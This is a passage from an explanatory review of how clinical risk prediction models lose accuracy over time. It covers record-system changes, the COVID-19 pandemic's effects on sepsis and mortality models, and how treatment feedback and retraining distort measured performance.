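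The largest recent follow-up, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), examines the Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates a patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The score's developers fitted the version studied to 2016 data, and the agency began using it in January 2019. The researchers applied the original coefficients to about 5.5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020 and counted the top tenth of scores as high risk.

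No measure of accuracy changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the 2020 scores, during the COVID-19 pandemic, PPV had dropped from 18.3% to 14.3%. The AUROC was stable, but the predictions no longer matched the outcomes among patients at highest predicted risk.

Almost all of the drop in PPV follows from the outcome becoming rarer. The share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score still flagged a tenth of all patients and caught about 48% of the true cases. These figures alone imply a PPV of about 18% in the first year and 14% in the last. When the researchers refitted the model without the inputs that had changed most or had the largest effects, PPV fell just as far.

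### A change of record system

Changes in record-keeping can reduce a model's accuracy more suddenly, and they can also affect how it ranks patients. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true years for 21,877 intensive-care stays at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care.

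When the hospital switched from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008, every measurement got a new code. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. Nurses still measured it as before, but a model fitted to item 211 no longer received any heart rate data.

Nestor and colleagues gave the models the same data in several forms. One form kept the 181 raw items, each under its own code. For another, they manually merged the codes for the same quantity into 68 groups. The heart-rate group, for instance, contained both the old code and the new one. The table gives the difference between each model's AUROC in 2003, the first test year, and its lowest AUROC in any later year.

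| Model | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Neural network for sequences (LSTM) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Neural network that allows for missing values (GRU-D) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For each test year, Nestor and colleagues trained the models from scratch on all the earlier records, so these results don't come from frozen models. Retraining failed at the switch because the earlier records contained none of the new codes. Most models with raw codes were slow to recover even afterwards, and the GRU-D network began to recover only after about two years of new data. A hospital that updated its model every year could therefore still have had a failing one for some time after the switch.

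Grouping worked much better, but experts had to create the groups, which apply only to this hospital's codes. An automatic method that matched codes by their written descriptions helped only some models. The logistic regression with raw codes was also weak to begin with, averaging an AUROC of 0.64 over the years, so it had less accuracy to lose than the random forest.

### Sepsis models on the same hospital's later records

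*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used Beth Israel's intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019. All the records came from MetaVision, so this study does not include a change of software. The researchers trained neural networks on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on three later periods. Four hours after a patient's admission, the networks predicted whether the patient would die, stay a long time, need a ventilator or develop sepsis.

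The networks lost the most accuracy in predicting sepsis and less in predicting death and ventilation. Guo and colleagues report that the AUROC for sepsis dropped by 0.090 in 2017–2019 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). They then translated the sepsis result into the number of errors among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert at a predicted risk of 10%.

| Trained on | 2008–10 | 2008–10 | 2008–16 | 2017–19 |
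|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | 2008–10 | 2017–19 | 2017–19 | 2017–19 |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 57% | 76% | 61% |
| Specificity | 72% | 64% | 68% | 74% |
| PPV | 22% | 16% | 22% | 23% |
| Missed cases among 11 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| False alarms among 89 | 25 | 32 | 29 | 23 |

After about nine years, the old model missed about 9 more cases and raised about 71 more false alarms per 1,000 patients. A model trained on the later patients (last column) did nearly as well on them as the old model had done in its own period. This shows that the old model was out of date and that sepsis itself had not become much harder to predict.

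Guo and colleagues also tested several algorithms designed to find patterns common to all periods, in the hope that these patterns would last. None performed substantially better than ordinary training on the records from 2008 to 2016.

The health news outlet STAT and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a similar test in 2022, described by Yang, Karstens and colleagues in *AI Gone Astray*. They took the published list of inputs to the Epic Sepsis Model, found the nearest equivalents in the Boston records and trained their own models on them. People sometimes take the study for evidence about Epic's own model, which the researchers did not have. The researchers also trained their own versions of a sepsis model from the company Dascena, which uses only age and six vital signs. They trained all the models on patients from 2008–2010 to predict the onset of sepsis,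 by the Sepsis-3 criteria, six hours ahead.

| AUROC | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
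| Dascena's inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The accuracy of the neural network with Epic's inputs held steady at first and then fell almost to chance. Yang and colleagues traced most of the decline to October 2015, when the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. Nine of the inputs, such as diabetes and heart failure, depended on those codes, and the network had been trained only on the old ones. A new network trained without the nine inputs had an AUROC of 0.671 in the last period, compared with 0.525 for the original. When the researchers trained and tested on all years together, including the nine inputs raised the AUROC only from 0.783 to 0.787.

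The codes do not explain the decline of the logistic regression, which lost 0.08 with or without them. A change in how doctors tested for infection may account for part of it. Staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care. Over the decade, screening tests for the resistant bacterium MRSA fell by 86% and blood cultures by 16%. The Sepsis-3 criteria define the time of onset partly by when doctors order a culture, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Both the label and the inputs had therefore shifted. All six models in the table lost between 0.02 and 0.06 from 2014–16 to 2017–19, as would be expected if something they shared had changed. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's mergers and partnerships had changed its patients, and perhaps its testing habits too.

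Yang and colleagues point out that these results do not measure the decay of Epic's product. The fall to 0.525 occurred in a neural network trained on intensive-care patients at one hospital, whereas version 1 of the Epic model is a logistic regression that hospitals use well beyond intensive care. The logistic reconstruction is closer to version 1, and its AUROC fell by 0.08. Even that model lacked some of Epic's inputs, which were not in the database, and nobody retrained it, as a hospital might have done. The study is good evidence that a model with inputs like Epic's can be fragile, but whether Epic's own model was fragile remains unknown.

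### What makes decay fast or slow

Many models lose hardly any accuracy over time. Zhou and colleagues simulated deployment at successive dates in six sources of medical data, testing each model on every later period. Models that predicted death from Boston intensive-care records had a fairly stable AUROC in the years after the software change. Nestor and colleagues studied nearly the same task at the same hospital, but their data included the 2008 switch, which greatly reduced accuracy. Models for deaths among patients waiting for a liver transplant (2005 to 2017) and for findings on chest X-rays (2010 to 2018) were also stable. The Boston dates are known only to within three years, which may hide short-lived drops.

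*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports a similar result for models of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. Their AUROC did not change significantly over the years. Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models, but too little to affect how useful they would be for decisions.

Zhou and colleagues' cancer data show that such stability can end when a registry changes what it records. The models predicted whether patients in a US registry would survive for five years, using records from 1975 to 2013. In 1983 the registry introduced a set of codes for how far a tumour had spread. It replaced them with a more detailed set in 1988 and dropped that set in 2003. The codes were informative, so newly trained models for lung cancer became much more accurate each time the registry introduced a set, and models that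 relied on a set lost much of their accuracy when the registry stopped using it.

Training on older data offered some protection. The performance of models trained only on the latest four years fell sharply in 2003 if those years all came after 1988. Models trained on the whole history since 1975 largely avoided the fall, probably because their training data included years without the codes. But models trained only on recent data did better in national COVID-19 records, where conditions changed from month to month and data were plentiful.

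The fast failures in these studies thus have an administrative cause. When a hospital or registry changes a code, any model that depends on the old code immediately loses an input. Vital signs are safer than diagnosis codes because a heart rate means the same thing under any coding system, but someone still has to map the new code to the old one. Nestor and colleagues' raw-code models had vital signs among their inputs and still failed, because nobody had mapped the codes.

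A falling outcome rate degrades a model slowly, mostly by worsening its calibration. EuroSCORE's ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell by roughly 7% a year on average, which halved it over a decade. A hospital that compared one year with the next could easily have attributed the change to chance. The likely cause is better treatment, which no hospital would want to reverse, so the only remedy is to recalibrate or replace the model.

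The effect of model type is less predictable. In Zhou and colleagues' colon and lung cancer data, neural networks and ensembles of decision trees ranked patients better than logistic regression for about four years, and worse after that. Davis and colleagues found that the complex models lasted longer, but they measured calibration, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured AUROC. Among the Boston sepsis models, the result depended on the inputs. The neural network lost far more than the regression with Epic's inputs (0.20 against 0.08), but less with vital signs alone (0.02 against 0.05).

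## The COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment

A model's slow loss of accuracy is hard to study because patients, treatment and record-keeping change together over years, and nobody can say exactly when the change began. In the spring of 2020, all three changed within weeks. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, people with minor injuries stayed at home, doctors saw outpatients by telephone or video, and wards filled with patients whose disease was absent from every model's training data. Each hospital knew the date of its first case, and many ran the same model before and after it. If a fixed formula suddenly behaved differently at that point, the pandemic is the likely cause. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because it changes conditions sharply without their arranging it.

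The pandemic's one serious weakness as a natural experiment is that many things changed at once and no group of hospitals was unaffected and could serve as a comparison. The timing of a drop in accuracy can show that the pandemic affected a model, but rarely which of the changes was responsible.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. At every hospital, a score of 6 or more counted as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day. The study lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. The last column below shows the share of patients who would have had an alert if the number of alerts had stayed at its earlier level.

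| Start of week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Share if alerts had stayed at 953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 14.7% |
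| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 14.6% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the daily number of alerts stayed between 863 and 983. From the third week before that case to the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, the number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The fall in patient numbers can explain part of that rise, even if nobody's health changed. Patients who come in for planned surgery are usually less ill than others, so their scores are seldom high. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, and the others set off as many as before, the 953 alerts would be spread over 6,634 patients, which gives 14%. This is the most that the missing patients can explain, because if some of them would have set off alerts, fewer than 953 would be left. Their absence therefore accounts for at most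 5 of the 11 percentage points, and for none of the 410 extra alerts a day.

In the weekly figures, the two effects came one after the other. By the second week after the first case, the number of patients had fallen almost as far as it would, but alerts had risen by only 9%. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients hardly changed, while alerts rose by another 44%.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been true, false or a mixture. They note that more than a quarter of the patients in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, and more alerts are appropriate when more patients are dangerously ill. Sepsis-3 covers infection with any microbe, so a patient with severe COVID-19 could count as a true case. Even then, the alert might not have helped because, as Wong and colleagues point out, many hospitals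 designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infections.

But more sepsis is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the 2018–19 Michigan validation, the model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it. At those rates, doubling the frequency of sepsis from 6.6% to 13.2% would raise the share of flagged stays only from 18% to 19%, because the two rates are just 16 percentage points apart. This comparison is rough, since the rates are per stay and come from one health system, but it suggests that scores also rose among patients with sepsis, patients without it, or both.

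### Why Michigan paused its alerts

Michigan Medicine stopped showing the alerts to staff in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained that the volume was untenable, and their complaints were the main reason for a later count of alerts, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The count showed that alerts at Michigan had risen around the time of the pause. Alerts also rose at most of the larger hospitals, while smaller hospitals varied. According to the published accounts, nurses noticed the problem, rather than a control chart or any other routine check.

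The usual explanation of the pause comes from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The letter attributes the pause to spurious alerts caused by changes in patients' demographic characteristics, and adds that the pandemic altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of its authors chaired the hospital committee that made the decision.

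One event can cause two forms of dataset shift: a change in the patients and a change in the relation between an input and the outcome. Suppose that 100 patients in a hospital have a fever, and 30 of them have bacterial sepsis. Then 100 more arrive with a fever from COVID-19, and none of them has bacterial sepsis. The risk of bacterial sepsis among patients with a fever falls from 30% to 15%, although nothing has changed for the first 100. A model with a COVID-19 test among its inputs could separate the two groups. Version 1 was older than the disease, so it had no such input, and its weights still reflected the earlier relation between fever and sepsis.

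This mechanism is plausible, but the letter gives no data to support it, such as the share of alerts that were false or the contribution of fever to the scores. The alert count, published four months later, described dataset shift only as a possible cause of the increase, and stated that cancelled operations and sicker patients could explain the larger share of patients with an alert. In the university's account, Karandeep Singh, an author of both publications, also gave sicker patients as one reason and dataset shift as another possible one. The description of the alerts as "spurious" is therefore the judgement of people close to the decision, and nobody has published a measurement that confirms it.

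The model was already performing poorly at Michigan before the pandemic, as the 2018–19 validation showed. The pandemic then greatly increased the number of alerts when nurses had the least time to check them. Determining whether its accuracy also fell would require results from the same hospital for the months before and after March 2020. The nine-hospital study by Lyons and colleagues cannot show this because its data begin in January 2020, leaving only about two months before March for comparison.

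More broadly, the letter was meant to give hospitals a checklist of causes of dataset shift, which Finlayson and colleagues sort into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The second group includes new treatments, such as statins, which made models of heart disease risk miscalibrated. It also includes unexpected events, such as the swine flu epidemic that Google's flu-tracking service failed to capture. The third group covers the behaviour of patients, who may seek tests with few or no symptoms after a celebrity's diagnosis, and of the clinicians who use a model. For example, radiologists who relied too much on software for reading mammograms became worse at detecting disease themselves.

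For each cause, Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and that a committee monitor the model's inputs and accuracy. After an unexpected event, they suggest temporarily switching the model off or retraining it, depending on what went wrong. Finding out what went wrong requires measuring the model's accuracy, which researchers have done for several other models.

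### Missing blood tests in cancer clinics

*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied a model that estimates the risk that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. University of Pennsylvania clinics had used it since January 2019 to prompt doctors to discuss wishes about care in serious illness with patients whose predicted risk exceeded 10%. An earlier prospective test had found an AUROC of 0.89. The new study covered 237,336 appointments and compared the period from January 2019 to February 2020 with June to December 2020.

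Between those periods, the model's sensitivity fell from 58.8% (95% confidence interval 55.8% to 61.9%) to 42.3% (36.8% to 47.8%). The share of appointments it rated high-risk fell from 35.0% to 28.2%, although the patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate were similar. The model was therefore missing patients it would probably have flagged a year earlier.

One cause was a lack of blood tests. The model uses laboratory results from the previous six months, and the share of appointments without any such results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for patients without recent results and 14.0% for the rest. Before the pandemic, patients without tests probably lacked them because their doctors saw no need for them. In 2020, some patients had no tests because they were avoiding the hospital, and the model gave them low scores too.

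The average predicted risk fell by 2.2 percentage points, from 13.2% to 11.0%. The share of appointments without test results rose by 6.4 points, and their predicted risk was 12.5 points lower than that of appointments with results. If that gap was about as large before the pandemic, missing tests lowered the average by about 0.8 points, roughly a third of the fall. Telephone and video appointments rose from almost none to 26%, but their average predicted risk was only 0.9 points lower than that of visits in person, so they could account for about another 0.2 points at most. The study does not identify what caused the rest. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have differed in ways they could not measure, such as how far their cancer had advanced.

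The preprint describes this as a substantial decline in performance. The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), also reports a substantial and lasting fall in the number of patients identified as high-risk, but adds that calibration and overall discrimination (how well the model ranks patients) did not decline markedly. These findings are compatible because, if everyone's predicted risk drops by a similar proportion, the patients stay in nearly the same order but fewer pass a fixed threshold of 10%. The clinics could then have recovered much of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold. Calibration must still have changed a little, since the average prediction fell by a sixth while the death rate held steady.

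### Different patients in an emergency department

At Southampton General Hospital in England, the main change during the pandemic was in which patients came to the emergency department. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) built a model to predict, at a nurse's first assessment, whether an emergency patient will be admitted. They trained it on 40,309 attendances from 2019. They tested it on stored records of 37,367 later attendances before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and 4,726 between the lockdown and the end of April.

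The AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, a small but statistically significant drop. When Duckworth and colleagues set the threshold in each period to catch 75% of admissions, the drop meant more false alarms among patients who went home. But precision (PPV), the share of predicted admissions that were correct, rose because fewer people came in with minor injuries and a larger share of patients needed admission. A hospital that tracked only PPV would have concluded that the model had improved.

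The weekly AUROC stayed within its normal range during March, although the mix of patients had already changed a great deal. Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether the later drop came from the new mix of patients or from a change in the relation between the inputs and admission. Record-keeping may have contributed. The department's software had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff more often entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult", which made the recorded complaint less useful for prediction. The hospital eventually added a COVID-19 category, but a model trained before then could only treat it as missing information. The remaining patients may also have been more alike and therefore harder to rank.

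### A deterioration score that coped with a new disease

The Deterioration Index, also from Epic, estimates whether a hospital patient will soon need intensive care or resuscitation, or die. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 392 COVID-19 admissions at Michigan Medicine between 9 March and 20 May 2020. Of these patients, 103 (26%) needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. Epic had built the index on patients from 2012 to 2016, but its AUROC for this new disease was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84), within the range of 0.76 to 0.82 that comparable indices from other developers have scored in patients without COVID-19.

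This is reasonable evidence that the index ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as it ranked other patients, but it is not a before-and-after comparison. Michigan had been running the index silently since late 2018, so earlier scores existed, but Singh and colleagues reported results only for COVID-19 patients.

At the chosen threshold, 74% of flagged patients deteriorated, and half of those were flagged at least 24 hours ahead. But the index caught only 39% of the patients who deteriorated. The 74% figure is also high largely because this group was so ill. The published figures imply a specificity of about 95%. With the same sensitivity and specificity on a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, about 30% of flagged patients would deteriorate.

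The index may have continued to work because it estimates the risk of deterioration from any cause. Its inputs, such as breathing rate and oxygen level, are abnormal in severe COVID-19 for the same reason as in other lung disease. The sepsis model had a narrower target, so a COVID-19 patient with a fever and fast breathing could score high on both models and be a true case for the index but a false alarm for a model of bacterial sepsis.

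### Two German hospitals without a fall in AUROC

The main contrary result comes from *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which tested models of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, one a community hospital and the other specialising in heart disease and diabetes. The researchers trained separate models for each hospital on earlier records and applied them to patients up to the end of 2021. None of the six models had a significantly different AUROC in any year, and the researchers concluded that neither accuracy nor the number of alerts worsened during the pandemic.

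The sepsis model at the heart centre looks stable. Its AUROC was 0.974 in 2019 and 0.984 in 2021, and it raised an alert for 12% to 13% of cases in every year. The sepsis model at the community hospital looks less stable. The last row of the table gives the highest PPV that this model could have had, which assumes that it caught every case of sepsis.

| Community hospital, sepsis | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
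|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Cases with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Cases with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Highest possible PPV | 14.1% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 9.7% |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the share of cases with an alert had risen by 45%, slightly more than the 43% in the American count. Since the share of missed cases stayed stable, nearly all the additional alerts must have been false. The pandemic probably did not cause the rise, which began earlier and continued at a fairly even pace. The researchers link it to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. The model's performance therefore decayed slowly, and the AUROC hardly reflected it.

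The study's design was also unlikely to reveal a short disruption, because results for a whole year combine the weeks of the first wave with much quieter months. The researchers labelled sepsis and delirium by discharge codes, which do not record when the illness began, so they evaluated each prediction at the end of the stay, when the record was complete. This evaluation would not have shown whether a model had begun to warn too late.

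### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death after surgery, which occurs in about 1% of patients. The balance between PPV and sensitivity worsened drastically during the pandemic, but the AUROC of the models built from decision trees was almost unaffected. This can happen when the outcome is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients die and the share of survivors who set off an alert rises from 5% to 10%, there are about 50 more false alarms for the same 10 deaths, although the ranking of patients may have changed only slightly. The stable AUROCs from Germany therefore do not contradict the lower sensitivity in Pennsylvania.

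The effect also depends on whether the pandemic changed the predictions or the outcome. In Pennsylvania the death rate was steady but the predictions fell, so the model missed more patients. With the Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score, the outcome became rarer, probably because people were staying away from hospitals, and the score's positive predictive value fell. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* measured 2016–2018 and 2019–2020 separately to distinguish gradual change from the shock of the pandemic. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Ravi Parikh said false positives had increased by about 18,000 by 2021.

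The choice of inputs also matters. The Pennsylvania model needed patients to keep having blood tests. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a model for a common type of lung cancer that uses only what doctors know at diagnosis. On later patients in US registry data spanning the COVID-19 years, it had an AUROC of 0.840 and stayed well calibrated without adjustment. The comparison is loose because the two models predict death over different periods in different patients, but a patient who skips later appointments will still have the inputs recorded at diagnosis.

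*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which tested ways to monitor models in Toronto, found that they also deteriorated during the pandemic. Parikh and colleagues recommend that health systems consider retraining their models in response. But a model retrained on data from 2020 alone could have learned to give little weight to a lack of blood tests, just when this was becoming informative about a patient's risk again. The predictions in Pennsylvania had begun to return to normal by the end of that year, presumably because patients were resuming routine care.

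## How treatment can make a working model look worse

Hospitals predict a patient's decline in order to prevent it. When they succeed, the patient's record shows no decline, and anyone who later compares the prediction with the outcome will count a useful alert as an error. This treatment feedback can make a model seem to lose accuracy even when it predicts as well as before. It may affect any study of a model whose alerts reached staff.

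*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns up to six hours ahead that a ward patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure. A doctor who sees the warning gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The record then shows a high predicted risk and no episode of low blood pressure, just as it would if the model had been wrong. The model therefore appears less accurate the more often doctors act on its alerts and the better the treatment works.

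### A worked example

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the model, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would have the event. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 events.

| | Without the model's influence | As recorded after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, event | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged, no event | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged, event | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged, no event | 890 | 890 |
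| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The model's PPV seems to have halved, and its sensitivity has dropped from 40 of 50 cases to 20 of 30. Its calibration also looks poor, because it predicted 40 events among the flagged patients and only 20 were recorded.

Only the negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who do not have the event, is the same in both columns. It depends entirely on patients without an alert, whose treatment the model did not change. This would no longer hold if staff could see these patients' scores, or watched the patients less closely because no alert had appeared.

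The pattern is different when an outcome becomes rarer for an unrelated reason. If the event rate fell from 5% to 3% while sensitivity stayed at 80% and specificity did not change, PPV would fall to 28%, but the negative predictive value would rise to 99.3%.

This difference helps to interpret the Veterans Health Administration's risk score, whose PPV fell as the outcome became rarer. If better care for the flagged veterans had caused the whole fall in the outcome rate, the number of missed cases would have stayed the same and sensitivity would have dropped from 48% to about 34%. Sensitivity hardly changed, so treatment feedback is not the main explanation.

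### Correcting the figures

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), derives formulas that recover a model's true accuracy from records that treatment has altered. The formulas require one quantity that the records do not contain, the change in the event rate caused by the model (CE). In the example, the event rate is 3% with the model and would be 5% without it, so CE is −0.02.

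true PPV = observed PPV − CE / alert rate

= 0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40

Dividing by the alert rate is necessary because CE is an average over all 1,000 patients, whereas all the prevented events belong to the 100 flagged ones. The formula for sensitivity starts from the missed cases, which treatment feedback does not affect, and compares them with the number of events there would have been without the model:

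true sensitivity = 1 − (missed cases as a share of all patients) / (observed event rate − CE)

= 1 − 0.01 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.80

Both results match the first column of the table. A similar formula recovers the specificity.

The hard part is estimating CE. A hospital could subtract the event rate before launch from the rate afterwards, but this would attribute every other change in patients and care to the model. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk and combine this with the share of patients who receive it:

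CE = (effect per treated patient × share treated) after launch − (the same product) before launch

If nobody received the treatment before launch, all 100 flagged patients received it afterwards, and it lowered their risk by 20 percentage points on average, CE would be −0.20 × 0.10 = −0.02.

Ansari and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86. They changed the outcomes in its data to simulate clinicians treating more of the flagged patients. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and effective, the observed AUROC fell to 0.24, although the model's predictions had not changed. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because, if treatment prevents nearly every event among the flagged patients, most of the remaining events occur in patients with low scores.

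They then tested the correction on a million simulated patients. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms and the observed PPV about 65% too low, so a true PPV of 40% would look like 14%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones.

The bias should be smaller in real hospitals, because the simulated treatment was extremely effective. Its settings imply that it cut the odds of the event about a thousandfold for the median patient.

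The simulation also did not test the main threat to the correction, which is an unmeasured factor that influences both who gets treated and who has the event. The method assumes that no such factor exists, and no data can confirm this. For example, a doctor may treat a patient because he looks grey and confused, even though nobody has recorded this. Such patients are also more likely to deteriorate, so the treatment seems less effective than it is. This could not happen in any of the four simulated scenarios, because clinicians gave no weight to information that the model lacked.

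If the hospital in the example estimated a benefit of 15 percentage points per treated patient instead of 20, CE would be −0.015 and the corrected PPV would be 35%. Ansari and colleagues show that the size of this error depends on how many extra patients the alerts cause staff to treat. If the treatment is a bed in an intensive care unit that is always full, the model can change who gets a bed but not how many patients do. The error would then be close to zero, provided the estimate of the treatment's effect was off by the same amount before and after launch.

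### When a harmful model looks accurate

A model can also look accurate while harming patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

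Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone has radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months, so growth rate predicts survival with an AUROC of 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. Twenty more patients have died, and the AUROC has risen to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

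Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a change in AUROC can mean benefit or harm, depending on who was treated before the model was deployed. Their proof covers a simple case with two kinds of patient in a constant mix, where the hospital had previously treated either everyone or nobody.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
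| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The last row is closest to a warning system such as a sepsis alert. If treating the high-risk patients helps them, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUROC falls. Real sepsis care does not fit the row exactly, since doctors already treated many patients before any alert existed. The table also cannot separate treatment feedback from a simultaneous change in patients or record-keeping.

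A second proof shows that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, meaning its predictions match the outcomes, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changed treatment made no difference. In the worked example, the flagged patients had a 40% risk before launch. If 40% of them still had the event afterwards, the alerts would have achieved nothing. A hospital that expects its model to save lives should therefore expect it to overestimate risk after launch. Calibration drift looks the same when an outcome becomes rarer.

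### Retraining on records that a model has altered

The usual remedy for decay is to retrain the model on recent patients. This worked in Guo and colleagues' Boston study, but the old model had not influenced the later records in that study. After deployment, the records include the effects of the model's alerts. In the worked example, a retrained model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the 100 flagged ones. If the alert threshold were 30%, the model would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them early, and 40 of every 100 would again have the event.

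When a hospital uses a model to deny treatment, retraining reinforces the model's error instead. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers a machine for oxygenating the blood only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital refuses the machine and the patient dies. After several years of such refusals, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. Even if the machine had improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them had received it.

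In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the effects of retraining. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and applied it to the next. They changed a set share of the deaths it correctly flagged to survivals, as if staff had acted on the alert and saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the altered records, always setting the threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

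The 2022 preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* reports that changing 5% of these deaths lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms per 100 survivors rose from 56 to 73. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect when some very sick patients in the training records had survived because of an alert.

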